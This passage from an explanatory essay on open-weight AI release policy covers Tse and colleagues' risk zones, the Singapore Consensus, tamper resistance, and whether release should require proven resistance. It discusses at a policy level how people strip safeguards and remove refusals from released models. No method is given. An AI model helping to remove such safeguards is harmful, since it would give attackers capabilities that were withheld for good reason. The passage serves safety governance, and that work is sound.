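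- **Red:** the model crosses a line such as one for biological or cyber danger. The developer should suspend release until a new evaluation.

Developers lose most of their controls when they release an open model, so Tse and colleagues would treat it as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. They would also base the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would need an outside audit and the most intensive evaluation, while one well below them would need much less. Developers should test again whenever the training data, the model's tools or the method of release changes materially.

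They describe tamper resistance as a central unsolved problem and want risk estimates for open models to include wider uncertainty because of it. They also state at one point that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are public. This is hard to reconcile with their description of data filtering as one of the most durable defences.

If a published model later moves into the red zone, the framework can only shift the response to the wider ecosystem. Tse and colleagues expect distribution platforms and companies that run the model to take over identity checks and monitoring of use. They consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open models and so has a stake in the answer.

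The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and is explicitly not a policy document. It describes filtered training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Its other priorities for open weights are worst-case tests before release, more reliable unlearning, tools for tracing harmful models, and stronger defences in society. The 2026 edition made defences in society a fourth main area of research because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

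That list of priorities does not include repairing altered copies. Tse and colleagues discuss corrections but point out that an update to an open model works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it.

### Whether release should depend on proven resistance

A government could go further than any of these rules and forbid the release of a powerful open model until its developer has proved that the safeguards withstand tampering. The main argument is that publication is irreversible and no later duty to repair will influence a malicious user. A release condition would also give developers a commercial reason to invest in tamper resistance.

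One objection is that no method could meet the condition. No defence tested so far has a guaranteed minimum durability against a determined attacker, and someone may invent a better attack the year after release. Applied literally, the condition would end open release for every model it covered.

That would mean losing benefits of open models. Besides their value to defenders, Tse and colleagues list independent audits, research that needs access to a model's internals, versions for languages that large companies neglect, and less concentration of power in a few firms. The hospital could no longer adapt a model to its patient records while keeping those records on its own machines.

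Opponents also argue that blocking one release achieves little if people can already download a comparable model. This argument is weaker when applied to a long series of releases.

The alternative is to put more of the duty on modifiers and hosts. Tse and colleagues want each of them to have governance suited to its role. This makes sense for accidents, which modifiers and hosts can detect and repair, but not for people who strip a model's safeguards and run it privately. Computation limits like the EU's one-third rule are also hard to set, because a limit low enough to cover someone removing refusals would cover nearly every hospital and hobbyist modifying a model too, unless it depended on the effect of the change instead of the computation used.

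Of these measures, only wider defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or patching software faster, still help after a safeguard has failed on a private copy, because they work whichever model an attacker uses. But they take time to build, and much of the cost falls on people who had no say in the release. Bengio and colleagues treat them as necessary because prevention can't be relied on once weights are public. That argument supports building these defences, but it doesn't justify releasing a model before they exist.

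Much of this dispute depends on what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. If it would add little danger, requiring proven resistance gives up the benefits of openness for almost no gain in safety. If it would give novices serious help with a biological weapon, the lack of any safeguard that could pass the test is a reason to keep the weights closed. Tse and colleagues' zones and the Code's requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable both roughly follow this logic.

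A condition based on what a model can do once its safeguards are removed is also easier to apply than one based on proven resistance. Testers can't prove that a safeguard will hold, however many attacks fail, but one successful attack is enough to show that a model is too dangerous to publish. A dangerous model can still pass if the testers are less skilled than later attackers, so the required safety margin has to be wide.
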